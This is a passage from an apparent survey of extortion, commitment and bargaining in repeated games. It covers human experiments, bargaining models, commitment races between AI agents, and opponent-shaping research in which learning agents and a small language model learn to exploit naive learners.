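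These results don't contradict Press and Dyson's theorem, because in both cases the player that adapts gives way. Press and Dyson fix the extortioner's strategy and let the responder adapt, and the responder gives in. Chen and Fu instead fix the responder's strategy, and the extortioner adapts by becoming fair.

### People against extortionate programs

A program that never changes its strategy is an ideal extortioner, so experimenters can use one to test whether people give in to extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each play 60 rounds against a program. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 euro cents. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program.

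Each participant faced one of four programs. Two were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5, and two were generous to matching degrees. All four made it worthwhile for the participant to cooperate in every round.

| Program | Program's payoff if the person always cooperates, cents per round | Actual payoff, cents per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion (factor 3) | 37.3 | 19.2 |
| Mild extortion (factor 1.5) | 33.1 | 20.8 |
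| Mild generosity | 30.0 | 23.5 |
| Strong generosity | 30.0 | 23.7 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the people they faced, as the theory requires, but less than the generous programs. People cooperated in 34 percent of rounds with the extortionate programs and 68 percent with the generous ones. This gap widened over time. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people playing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those playing a generous one.

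When people facing strong extortion reduced their cooperation by 10 percent, they lost 1.1 cents per round and the program lost 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues regard this reduction as costly punishment. More than half the participants said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

The players may not have had time to learn that cooperation paid. Hilbe and colleagues reply that the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives. The incentives were indeed similar. Always cooperating earned about 9 cents more per round than always defecting against strong extortion, and about 8 cents more against strong generosity. But the generous programs were easier to learn from, because they opened by cooperating and sometimes cooperated after mutual defection. The extortionate programs did neither, so a player stuck in mutual defection had to give up 10 cents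 to find out whether the program would cooperate in return. Under strong extortion, the program still defected in the next round 46 percent of the time. Slow learning may therefore explain part of the gap.

### The longer experiment

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015) got the opposite result with the same two strong programs in *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*. They told 64 students that they were playing a computer program and had each student play 500 rounds. The table puts both sets of payoffs on the same scale, with 3 for mutual cooperation.

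| | Hilbe and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 60 | 500 |
| Participants knew they faced a program | No | Yes |
| Strongly extortionate program's payoff | 1.92 | 2.94 |
| Strongly generous program's payoff | 2.37 | 2.26 |
| Person's payoff against strong extortion | about 1.3 | 1.70 |
| Cooperation with extortionate programs | 34% | 68% |
| Cooperation with generous programs | 68% | 65% |

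The cooperation rates for the first experiment combine the mild and strong programs. People cooperated with the generous programs about equally often in both experiments, so almost all of the difference is in how they treated extortion.

In the longer experiment, cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56 percent in the first 100 rounds to 76 percent in the last 100, and half of these programs averaged more than 3 per round. Xu and colleagues explain that people learned slowly because defecting earns more in any single round, while the benefit of cooperating comes only in later rounds. A year later the same five researchers published under a more cautious title, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016).

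Length probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the gap appeared early. In the first 100 rounds of the longer experiment, participants cooperated 56 percent of the time, already well above the 30 to 40 percent that Hilbe and colleagues saw at any stage. What participants knew about their opponent seems at least as important. In the German experiment, according to a reanalysis in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, participants learned only that they had been matched with an opponent for many rounds.

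Knowing that the opponent is a program could make people more willing to accept for two reasons. Xu and colleagues cite findings that people care less about fairness when they play against computers. Knowing this also removes any hope that refusing will win better terms. People in the earlier experiment could still hope for better terms, so some of what Hilbe and colleagues call punishment may have been an attempt to get them. In the longer experiment, people cooperated 61 percent of the time even after the extortionate program defected, compared with 22 percent after a defection by any program in the earlier one.

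The two experiments differ in length, in what participants knew and in who took part, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed to the different results. A cleaner test would vary length and information separately. The difference in results matters when choosing which program to deploy, because extortion earned 19 percent less than generosity in one experiment and 30 percent more in the other.

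### People extorting people

Unlike a program, a person can be tempted to relent. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) paired 102 students with each other for 49 rounds, using the same payoffs as in the 2014 experiment. Fifteen pairs played without a bonus for winning. In 18 pairs, one randomly chosen player would receive a bonus of 10 euros for finishing at least 10 percent ahead of the other. In the remaining 18, either player could win that bonus.

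| | No bonus | Bonus for one player | Bonus for either player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds of mutual defection | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Average payoff, cents per round | 23.1 | 18.9 | 19.0 |

Of the 18 players who could win the bonus when their partners could not, ten won it. Their partners often defected in response, which lowered both players' earnings, but nearly all of the extortioners became less likely to answer cooperation with cooperation between the first 30 rounds and the last 19. They earned much more than the generous players in the first group, though they would have earned less without the bonus.

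The bonus works like the bet of Schelling's house buyer, which made paying a higher price too expensive for him. It more than doubled the roughly 9.30 euros that an average player in the middle column earned from the game itself. Full cooperation would have brought 14.70 euros from the rounds but no bonus. A player who expected to win therefore had good reason not to relent, and the partner, who knew about the bonus, had good reason to believe that the player wouldn't.

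Becks and Milinski acknowledge that this behaviour isn't extortion in Press and Dyson's strict sense. Nobody enforced an exact ratio, and the players moved between more and less generous play. The analysis of extortioners covers only pairs in which one player finished at least 10 percent ahead, so it was bound to find unequal payoffs. The extortioners' refusal to soften is more informative, because a player can finish ahead without becoming less cooperative over time.

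Partners were less keen to play again with extortioners than with generous players. They rated afterwards how much they would like to play with the same person again, on a scale from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). The average was 2.0 for generous players and 5.1 for extortioners when only the extortioner could win the bonus. In a market where people choose their partners, this would be a further disadvantage of extortion.

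Unequal power can take the place of a bonus. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 13 of the more powerful players in one treatment behaved extortionately and 16 did not. The extortioners cooperated in 37 percent of rounds and earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 cents for the others. The extortioners' partners cooperated in 59 percent of rounds and earned 16.1 cents, so the weaker players gave in even though a person was extorting them.

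D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, compared settings in which extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium with settings in which it isn't. People tried to extort in both, but they succeeded only when extortion was part of an equilibrium. When it wasn't, their attempts caused cooperation to break down. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma shows why equilibrium matters. If the responder always cooperates, an extortioner would earn even more by always defecting, so the responder has no reason to expect it to keep to the milder policy of extortion unless something other than its payoffs commits it to that policy.

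## When both sides have committed

A responder that has bound itself to refuse skewed offers is as committed as an extortioner. If they meet and neither can change its policy, both get the fallback payoff for as long as they play, as two extortioners do. Each would have done better by accepting the other's terms. Bargaining theorists have tried to explain why two sides that can foresee this outcome would still commit to incompatible demands.

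### Why both sides ask for too much

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, turned Schelling's informal account of commitment into a two-stage model. Both sides first announce demands simultaneously. Each then privately learns how much it would lose by backing down and decides whether to do so. Dutta (2011) notes in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* that if backing down is unlikely to bring a large loss, every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement.

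In a simplified version, two agents divide a pie worth 1, which they would split evenly if neither were committed. Each can try to commit to a minimum share, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. If only one succeeds, the other agent takes what is left. If both succeed and their minimum shares add up to more than 1, both get nothing.

Suppose the other agent tries to commit to half. An agent that also asks for half is sure of 0.5. If it asks for everything, it gets 1 when only its own attempt succeeds, nothing when both succeed, and 0.5 when its own attempt fails. Asking for everything is better on average if q, the probability that an attempt succeeds, is below one half. Both agents asking for half is therefore an equilibrium only if attempts succeed at least half the time.

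*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) adds a small cost, c, for attempting to commit, which rules out modest demands. The simplified version of the argument has three steps.

1. Committing to half is pointless. An uncommitted agent gets half anyway against an opponent that asks for half, and it can still take what is left if the opponent asks for more. So nobody pays c to commit to half or less.
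2. All the remaining demands are above half, and any two of them are incompatible. Asking for 0.6 leads to conflict exactly as often as asking for everything, so an agent that commits at all asks for everything.
3. Against an opponent that tries to take everything, an uncommitted agent gets (1 − q)/2 on average. An agent that also tries to take everything gets (1 − q²)/2 − c, which is more if c is below q(1 − q)/2.

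Both agents therefore try to take everything, and they end in conflict with probability q².

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Payoff from staying uncommitted against a committer | Payoff from committing too, before the cost | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.450 | 0.495 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 25% |
| 0.90 | 0.050 | 0.095 | 81% |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 98% |

In the last row, each agent nearly doubles its payoff by committing, yet both end up with about 2 percent of what they would have had if neither could commit. *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (Miettinen, 2022) traces the logic to the economist Frederik Zeuthen's work in 1930. The more the other side demands, the less an agent gains by avoiding a conflict, and the more reason it has to respond with its own commitment.

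If attempts to commit never fail, an agent can't gain by committing against an opponent that is certain to demand everything, so one agent can take the whole pie while the other gives in. But if the agents have no way to tell which of them should give in, each commits with probability 1 − 2c in this example's symmetric equilibrium. With c at 0.01, they conflict 96 percent of the time. Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2007 working paper, *Disagreement and Authority*, concludes that the only alternative to costly conflict is a relationship in which one side has much more authority than the other.

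People did much better in an experiment by Chlaß and Miettinen. Pairs divided 12 euros, and an impasse left the proposer with 2 and the responder with nothing. When both could commit beforehand, both tended to commit to an even split, and in later rounds they lost almost nothing to disagreement. The theory had predicted that the proposer would stay uncommitted and the responder would demand 10. Commitments were free and always held, so the experiment doesn't test the argument about costly attempts that may fail. But the results suggest that a shared idea of what is fair can keep simultaneous commitments compatible.

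### A war of attrition

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, both sides find out whose commitment held. But real bargainers often can't tell whether an opponent is bound or pretending, which is the situation Abreu and Gul study in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000). In their central case, two players make incompatible demands and then wait.

1. Each player has a small probability z of being stubborn, which means that it insists on a fixed share and never accepts less. Otherwise it is an ordinary player that wants the best deal it can get.
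2. An ordinary player makes the same demand as a stubborn one. In his lecture notes *Bargaining and Reputation* (Levin, 2006), the economist Jonathan Levin explains that a player who reveals that it isn't stubborn has more or less admitted defeat, because the other then has no reason to give in.
3. Each ordinary player now has only to choose when to give in. If one were likely to do so at a predictable later moment, the other would wait for that moment. So both must give in at random times.
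4. Each gives in at whatever rate leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving in.
5. The longer a player holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn. Both players' reputations for stubbornness reach certainty at the same time, and by then every ordinary player has given in.

The rate in step 4 comes from comparing what a player loses and gains by waiting. Suppose the first player demands A, the second demands B, and the first has discount rate r. The first player could have 1 − B immediately, so it loses r(1 − B) per period by waiting. If the second player gives in, the first gets A instead of 1 − B, a gain of A + B − 1. The two balance when the second player gives in at the rate

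r(1 − B)/(A + B − 1).

With both demands at 0.7 and r at 0.1, this is 0.075 per period. If z is 1 percent, the probability that a player who is still holding out is stubborn doubles about every nine periods and reaches 100 percent after 61. One of them usually gives in much sooner, after about seven periods on average. But each ordinary player expects only 0.3 of the pie, which it could have had by accepting at the start. Their two shares add up to 0.6, and delay uses up the other 0.4.

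Greater patience on both sides doesn't reduce this loss. If both discount rates were 0.05, the players would concede half as often, wait twice as long and still expect 0.3 each.

### Who gives in

When the players differ, one would take longer to make the other certain that it is stubborn. That player must give in immediately with some probability, so that if it doesn't, its reputation jumps far enough for both players' reputations to reach certainty at the same time. Fanning and Wolitzky's (2020) survey of this research, *Reputational Bargaining*, gives the general formula. The table applies it to small changes in the example.

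| Situation | Chance that the second player gives in at once | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand 0.7, r = 0.1, z = 1% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| First player's discount rate is 0.05 | 90% | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| First player is 10% likely to be stubborn | 90% | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| First player demands only 0.6 | 68% | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Patience helps because an impatient opponent will wait only if there is a good chance that the patient player will soon give in. The patient player must therefore give in more often, so it looks more stubborn whenever it doesn't. The last row shows a similar effect. A player does better by demanding 0.6 than 0.7 because the smaller demand leaves its opponent with more to lose by waiting.

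As stubborn players become very rare, the delay disappears. Abreu and Gul show that the players' shares are then inversely proportional to their discount rates, provided the possible stubborn players make a wide enough range of demands. A player with a discount rate of 0.05 gets two thirds against one with a rate of 0.1.

The same calculation suggests who gives in over the skewed policy. Suppose a responder insists on 3 per round and a committer insists on 3.5, and both get 2 while neither yields. Compared with giving in, the committer loses 1 per round while holding out and gains 0.5 per round if it wins, while the responder loses 0.25 and gains 0.75. For both to remain willing to wait, an ordinary responder must give in at six times the rate of an ordinary committer, so the responder's reputation for stubbornness grows six times as fast. If each is 1 percent likely to be stubborn, the committer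 gives in immediately with probability 0.98. To avoid this, the committer would have to be thought at least 46 percent likely to be stubborn.

A committer that publishes its code is certain to be stubborn, so an ordinary responder that has read the code gives in at once. If only the responder has published a binding rule, the other side gives in. If both have published binding rules, they get 2 each forever.

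If players choose their demands before they know whether they will be bound, hidden commitment may cause no conflict. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a 1999 model by Kambe in which each player makes a demand and then becomes committed to it with some probability, without the other player knowing whether it has. A player that demands too much has to give in, so both choose compatible demands and agree immediately, even if commitment is likely. If they are equally patient and their commitment probabilities are 10 and 1 percent, the first would get two thirds and the second one third. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, demanding too much carries no such penalty, because everyone sees when an attempt to commit fails, and the players then bargain as if they had never tried.

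These equilibrium predictions require players to form correct expectations about each other. Wolitzky (2012), in *Reputational Bargaining With Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, drops this requirement and calculates how much a player can guarantee itself knowing only that its opponent is rational. By choosing the right demand, a player with a 1 in 10 chance of becoming committed can guarantee 30 percent of the pie, and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance can guarantee 13 percent.

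Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer ran laboratory versions of Abreu and Gul's game for *Bargaining and reputation* (2015) and found that participants imitated the stubborn types the experimenters had introduced.

*Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models commitments that each have some chance of lapsing, after which the negotiator can make a new one. The two sides start with incompatible demands and agree once one commitment lapses. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster.

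### Commitment races

An agent that can choose when to commit has a reason to do so first, since the other must then choose a reply. In 2019, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called the likely result the commitment races problem. An agent that cares about consequences can influence others like it as soon as they learn or predict what it has committed to. It would choose better terms if it thought for longer, but another agent may commit in the meantime. All of them would benefit if everyone took the time to learn, but each gains by committing slightly before the others. Highly intelligent agents still face this problem, because they may make their most important commitments before they have thought much.

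Even a well-meant early commitment can cause harm. If an agent commits to punishing anyone who rejects the split recommended by one formula for fair bargaining, it may punish an agent that sincerely follows another formula. The commitment could include an exception for arguments the agent hadn't considered, or a promise to compensate anyone it punishes by mistake. But an opponent can defeat the exception by making an offer that expires before the agent has time to think.

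One reply is that committing first helps only against an agent that gives way to whoever commits first. A responder can treat a commitment made to exploit it as an unfair offer. If it refuses such commitments often enough to make them unprofitable, nobody gains by hurrying to commit. This seems right but incomplete. The responder needs this rule for refusing before the other side commits, so the rule is an early commitment too. The responder must also distinguish exploitation from an honest disagreement about fairness.

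A responder could also decline to find out what others have committed to. An agent that expects nobody to read its commitment has no reason to make it. But Schelling warned that avoiding news of a commitment is useless once the other side is bound. If both sides avoid finding out, each may commit without knowing that the other has.

Committing in small steps is another alternative to a race. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes research on "disarmament", in which players take turns giving up options and each checks the other's last step before taking its own. If players can give up ways of randomizing as well as actions, they can always reach cooperation this way. If they can give up only actions, they sometimes can't, and there is no known fast, general method for working out when cooperation is reachable.

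### Agents that choose when to commit

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni (2026) tries to describe this kind of situation without assuming that agents are in equilibrium. The model starts from program equilibrium, in which each side submits a program that can read the other's. It divides bargaining at time T, the first moment when each agent knows which program the other has committed to.

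After T, the programs bargain. They report their demands and what they will do if bargaining fails, until the demands are compatible or both sides are locked in. A program's demand can depend on the program it faces. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually accept that. Otherwise, it might accept no less than half and fight if the two programs disagree. Such a program gets everything from one that it can prove will give in, but settles for half against another like itself.

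Before T, each agent can commit to restrictions on its program, open or close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. Restrictions can be partial. For instance, an AI system might hand over later decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory, or to one whose published specification requires it to treat both sides impartially. Either choice would influence the other agent's expectations without committing the system to a particular demand.

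In the model, an agent can have a reason to close a channel. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will. In the meantime, Bob might commit to a high demand, but only if he expects it to influence her. Alice can try to remove that incentive by visibly closing her channel until she can commit, though Bob might do the same to her. A program can also depend on whether the other agent read it before committing to its own. It could then refuse to yield to an agent that deliberately avoided reading it, so that the agent would gain nothing by not reading.

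Abreu and Gul's players know how likely the other side is to be stubborn, whereas DiGiovanni's agents may be wrong about each other. If Alice expects Bob to accept half and Bob expects Alice to accept 30 percent, Alice may commit to demanding 50 percent and Bob to demanding 70. They would then fight, although neither would have chosen that demand with better information.

In the post, DiGiovanni notes several limits of the model. It assumes that commitments are fully credible and that agents have no private information. It doesn't represent the choices of developers, who might train their systems to be cooperative. It also leaves out reputation, because only two agents interact at a time. That is a serious gap for a responder deciding whether to refuse, since much of the benefit a refusal can bring comes from agents it will meet later. DiGiovanni expects that adding private information and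 less credible commitments wouldn't change which remedies look most promising, but the model is qualitative and can't be used to estimate how often agents would fight.

One reader of the post pointed out that incompatible commitments need not destroy everything. Suppose each side commits to taking 51 percent and to destroying whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 percent. If one side demanded 70 percent under the same rule, it would end up with 28 percent and the other with 9. Without the extra destruction, a side that demanded 70 percent would still get 49 and so would risk nothing by being greedy. The loss grows with the disagreement, as it does with descending bargains.

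### Making failure less costly

Two agents can also leave the bargaining as it is and change only what happens if it fails. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed this idea under the name "safe Pareto improvement", and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on it in April 2026. A Pareto improvement makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. It is safe if this holds however the agents would have bargained, so nobody has to estimate how likely they were to agree.

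For example, suppose one agent insists on 3 per round in the prisoner's dilemma and the other on 3.5. If neither yields, both would defect in every round and get 2. Before they start, they arrange that in a standoff they will both cooperate in one round out of five, which gives each of them 2.2 per round. This makes each better off by 0.2 per round if they fail to agree, without changing any agreement they would have reached or requiring either to concede anything about the split.

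This works only if it doesn't change how the agents bargain. In the war of attrition, players who lose less from each round of delay wait longer, and the extra waiting can cancel out everything they saved. With a fallback of 2.2, the responder loses only 0.05 per round by holding out, compared with 0.25 before, so it has much less reason to give in.

Oesterheld and Conitzer deal with this by having each side send a representative, such as a program, with altered goals. The representatives value a milder standoff exactly as they would have valued the original one. Their game therefore has the same structure as before, and Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives play it the same way. The people or agents they represent benefit because any standoff is now the milder one.

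The target of a threat can use a similar device without the other side's cooperation. It adopts a surrogate goal, which means it starts giving in to threats against something it doesn't really value as readily as it does to threats against things it does value. If the surrogate is slightly easier to threaten, a threatener should choose it. If the threatener then carries out the threat, it destroys nothing the target cares about. However, the threatener must believe that the target will act on the new goal, and the target must take care that the change doesn't attract more threats.

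Safe Pareto improvements need credibility too. Each side must be able to check that the other's representative has its altered goals and will keep to the milder standoff. The two sides must also agree on which improvement to use. One agent might insist on an arrangement that gives it most of the savings, which would restart the original dispute on a smaller scale.

A milder standoff also makes refusal a weaker deterrent, because whoever chooses the committer's policy will look at the real payoffs, whatever values its representative has. If the fallback is worth 2.2 instead of 2, the responder can accept the skewed policy only 61 percent of the time, rather than 66 percent, and still keep it unprofitable. But the responder loses only a fifth as much from each refusal as it would with a fallback of 2.

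## What learning systems and language models do

Agents that learn by trial and error shift their play towards whatever has earned them more, without starting from a view about fairness or credible threats. Whether such an agent accepts or rejects a committed policy therefore depends on the assumptions about the other agent built into its learning rule.

### Why a naive learner accepts every offer

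*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a naive learner as one that treats the other agent as a static part of its environment. At each step, it changes its policy in the direction that would raise its own payoff if the other agent's policy stayed the same.

A simplified repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs of the four-round game, shows the result. Suppose the committer cooperates with probability x after a round in which the responder cooperated, and never after one in which it defected. If the responder cooperates in a share y of all rounds, their long-run averages are

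- responder: 2 + (3x − 2)y;
- committer: 2 + (3 − 2x)y.

When x is above two thirds, the responder's payoff rises with y, so a naive responder increases y until it cooperates in every round. At x = 0.75, it gets 2.25 and the committer gets 3.5, as in the skewed bargain. It would also cooperate fully at x = 0.67, for a gain of only 0.01. Its learning rule doesn't account for the possibility that a lower y now would bring a higher x later, so it never has a reason to refuse.

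Two naive learners do badly together. Each time the committer cooperates, it gives up 2, so a naive committer lowers x. Once x is below two thirds, the responder lowers y, and both end up defecting and getting 2 each. In experiments by Foerster and colleagues, pairs of naive learners that started with random policies usually learned to defect, each accepting the other's policy without trying to change it.

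### Learning to influence another learner

Opponent shaping means learning to influence how the other agent learns. Foerster and colleagues introduced one such method, LOLA. A LOLA learner estimates what its payoff will be after the other agent's next naive update, and adjusts its own policy to steer that update.

In the simplified game, a naive responder's next update changes y by η(3x − 2), where η is the size of its learning step. Raising x therefore increases the update, and the committer gains 3 − 2x for each unit by which y rises. A naive committer considers only its immediate loss from raising x, which is 2y per unit. A LOLA committer raises x as long as

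3η(3 − 2x) > 2y.

With η at 0.3, the committer and the responder settle at x = 2/3 and y = 0.75. The committer then gets 3.25 and the responder gets its fallback payoff of 2, so the committer takes the entire gain. It has learned to cooperate just often enough to keep the responder cooperating.

When two LOLA learners meet, the outcome is much fairer. Foerster and colleagues found that such pairs learned to play tit for tat and so cooperated. They also found that either agent in a pair of naive learners would gain by switching to LOLA, but that an agent gained nothing further by anticipating a LOLA learner's own look-ahead.

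*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes several limitations of LOLA: it requires the other agent's learning rule, relies on noisy estimates, and accounts for only the next update. Model-free opponent shaping, which Chris Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, removes these restrictions by treating the other agent's whole course of learning as one long game. Each move in the long game is a policy for an entire episode of the ordinary game, and the other agent updates between episodes. The shaping agent learns by trial and error which sequence of policies earns the most in total. In the prisoner's dilemma, it learned to extort naive learners without being programmed to do so.

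Best Response Shaping, a 2024 method by Milad Aghajohari and colleagues, trains an agent against an opponent that plays the best response to the agent's current policy. This is a Stackelberg game in which the agent in training is the committer. But an opponent that always plays the best response never refuses, so the agent can't learn from it how much it would lose if an opponent refused.

### Shaping a language model

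Garcia Segura and colleagues tested opponent shaping on a small language model, gemma-2-2b-it. They trained one copy as a naive learner, which updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The other copy, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, and its prompt included a running count of past outcomes. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
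|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In chicken, the shaper drove straight and the naive learner swerved, which was the learner's best response. In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner's payoff was much too low for acceptance to explain. It could have secured 1 by always defecting, but it kept cooperating with a shaper that almost always defected. In matching pennies, it also did worse than the average of 0 it could have gotten by tossing a coin.

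A learner that treats its opponent as fixed can end up below its fallback payoff if the opponent changes faster than the learner adapts. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent shaping the learner's behavior first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady so that the learner would keep cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to zero. By then the learner may have tried defecting too rarely to discover that defecting gave it a higher payoff.

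The same ability can help both sides. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best if both go after the stag, but a hunter who does so while the other hunts hares risks going hungry. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on hares, while every pair with a shaper settled on the stag.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave an ordinary learner some of the shaper's extra information, and found that this alone didn't produce shaping. But they used one small model, restricted to single-word moves. A larger model that could discuss its reasons might be harder to exploit, or better at exploiting others.

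### Whether mutual extortion ends in cooperation

In most recent experiments, two shapers cooperate with each other, even though shaping a naive learner can lead to extortion and two fixed extortionate strategies drive each other into constant defection.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) improved the training of shapers by correcting how they assign credit. A naive learner usually updates on a batch of B games played in parallel. One action in one game changes the update by only about 1/B, but the changed update then affects all B games that follow. Earlier methods gave too much weight to the current game and missed this effect on later games. The new method adds up the effects across the batch, and agents trained with it learned to cooperate in standard social dilemmas.

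In their explanation of cooperation, an agent that practises on naive learners learns to extort them by rewarding cooperation often enough to encourage more of it. When it meets another agent with the same training, each responds to the other's rewards by cooperating more. Both kinds of opponent matter, because naive learners move the agent away from constant defection and other shapers prevent it from keeping the larger share.

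Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, produced the same effect without separate naive learners and shapers. They trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against another learning agent and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy that chose each move based on the previous round. The agents had to infer from the moves which kind of opponent they faced.

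The agents learned to cooperate with each other. To find out why, Weis and colleagues took the process apart.

1. They trained an agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent within a game and switch to the best response.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, taking the larger share while the frozen agent adapted.
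3. They then trained two extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during a game, and the updates between games reinforced the change.

Unlike Press and Dyson's extortioners, these agents are also best responders, so each can give way to pressure from the other during a game.

Cooperation gave way to mutual defection when Weis and colleagues told agents at the start whom they were facing, or removed the fixed strategies from training. An agent that already knows its opponent's identity doesn't need to adapt during the game, so the opponent has less to gain by rewarding it. The researchers also gave both learners the same training, which makes an equal outcome more likely. It remains unclear what happens when one agent adapts more quickly or has met more stubborn opponents.

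Other methods build something like refusal into the learning rule. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, which scales to more than two agents. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's usual play. The method adds to an agent's own advantage a term proportional to

(its own accumulated past advantage) × (the other agent's present advantage).

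If the agent has been doing better than usual, this term favours actions that help the other agent. If it has been doing worse, the term favours actions that hurt the other agent, even if they also do the agent itself some harm.

Even without such a term, a learner can acquire the habit of refusing. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to make and answer offers. In some cases the networks forced fairer results by using threats that are non-credible under standard theory. A threat that an agent rarely has to carry out reduces its reward only slightly during training, so training may do little to remove it.

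### Infra-Bayesian haggling

*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, an online essay, proposes an agent that begins with what it would most like the other agent to be doing, whereas a naive learner begins with what the other agent is doing. The name comes from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which a hypothesis can specify some features of the world and leave others completely open. The agent's hypotheses specify which replies are possible after each move, but not their probabilities. The value of a hypothesis is the payoff the agent can guarantee itself if the hypothesis is true.

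The agent repeats five steps:

1. It lists the hypotheses that fit everything it has seen so far.
2. It keeps those that promise the highest payoff.
3. It picks one of these at random, giving more weight to those it considered likelier at the start.
4. It works out the best policy if that hypothesis is true.
5. It follows this policy until the other agent does something the hypothesis rules out, then returns to the first step.

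In the prisoner's dilemma, the most attractive hypothesis is that the other agent will always cooperate, no matter how often one defects. Two haggling agents therefore both start by defecting, and each immediately sees that its hypothesis was wrong. Each then tries slightly less ambitious hypotheses, such as that the other will tolerate defection in most rounds. They keep lowering their demands until both can get what they currently expect.

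Suppose two agents both start by demanding 5, lower their demands steadily, and settle as soon as the demands are compatible. How fast each agent lowers its demand then determines the split.

| How fast agent 1 lowers its demand, compared with agent 2 | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equally fast | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 times as fast | 2.50 | 3.33 |
| Twice as fast | 2.14 | 3.57 |
| Three times as fast | 2.00 | 2.00 |

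In the last row, agent 1's demand reaches 2 while agent 2 is still asking for 4, more than it can get from an agent that insists on at least 2. Agent 1 then falls back on the hypothesis that anything might happen. Nothing can contradict this hypothesis, so agent 1 defects forever, and agent 2 eventually does too. Conceding slowly is profitable up to a point, but conceding too slowly leaves both agents with the fallback payoff.

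An agent's speed depends on how many ambitious hypotheses it starts with. A designer who wanted a larger share could therefore give the agent more of them, which would act as a partial commitment to a high demand.

Agents with compatible demands must also begin the agreed pattern together. The essay's solution is a "password" hypothesis, which is that the other agent will cooperate once one has played a particular sequence of moves. If both agents happen to finish their passwords at the same time, each sees the cooperation it expected, and neither has a reason to change. The agents need many passwords of different lengths to make this likely.

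A haggling agent facing a committer that never changes its policy refuses at first and accepts later. It tests every hypothesis under which it would get more than 2.25 before settling for the skewed bargain. By refusing early, it also learns whether better terms are available.

The essay proves that this is safe in the long run. If one of the agent's hypotheses about the other agent is true, a sufficiently patient agent gets at least close to the payoff that hypothesis guarantees. A second result extends this to every hypothesis of the permitted kind, if the agent considers more of them as it becomes more patient. Both proofs assume that no early move does permanent damage, so they don't cover a committer that answers the first refusal by defecting forever.

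The essay conjectures that when two haggling agents meet, either they will come close to an outcome that neither can improve on without hurting the other, or one will get only its minimax payoff. A later review, by someone who had guided the work, calls the argument informal and says it still lacks even a rigorous conjecture. With three or more agents, two can settle with each other and leave the third with nothing. The method also handles random behaviour poorly, because the agent can drop a hypothesis only if that hypothesis rules something out.

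### Agents that can sign contracts

A learning agent can also receive an explicit offer. In 2022, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell described formal contracts in which one agent proposes binding payments that depend on what the agents do, and the other can accept or reject the contract before play begins.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract could require anyone who defects to pay the other player 2.1. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 2.9 instead of 5, while cooperating with a defector earns 2.1 instead of 0. Each player therefore does best by cooperating, whatever the other does, and both get 3.

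However, the proposer could ask for a fee of 0.9 per round. The responder would get 2 by refusing and 2.1 by signing, which would give the proposer 3.9. The contract would solve the prisoner's dilemma but leave the players with an ultimatum game over the fee.

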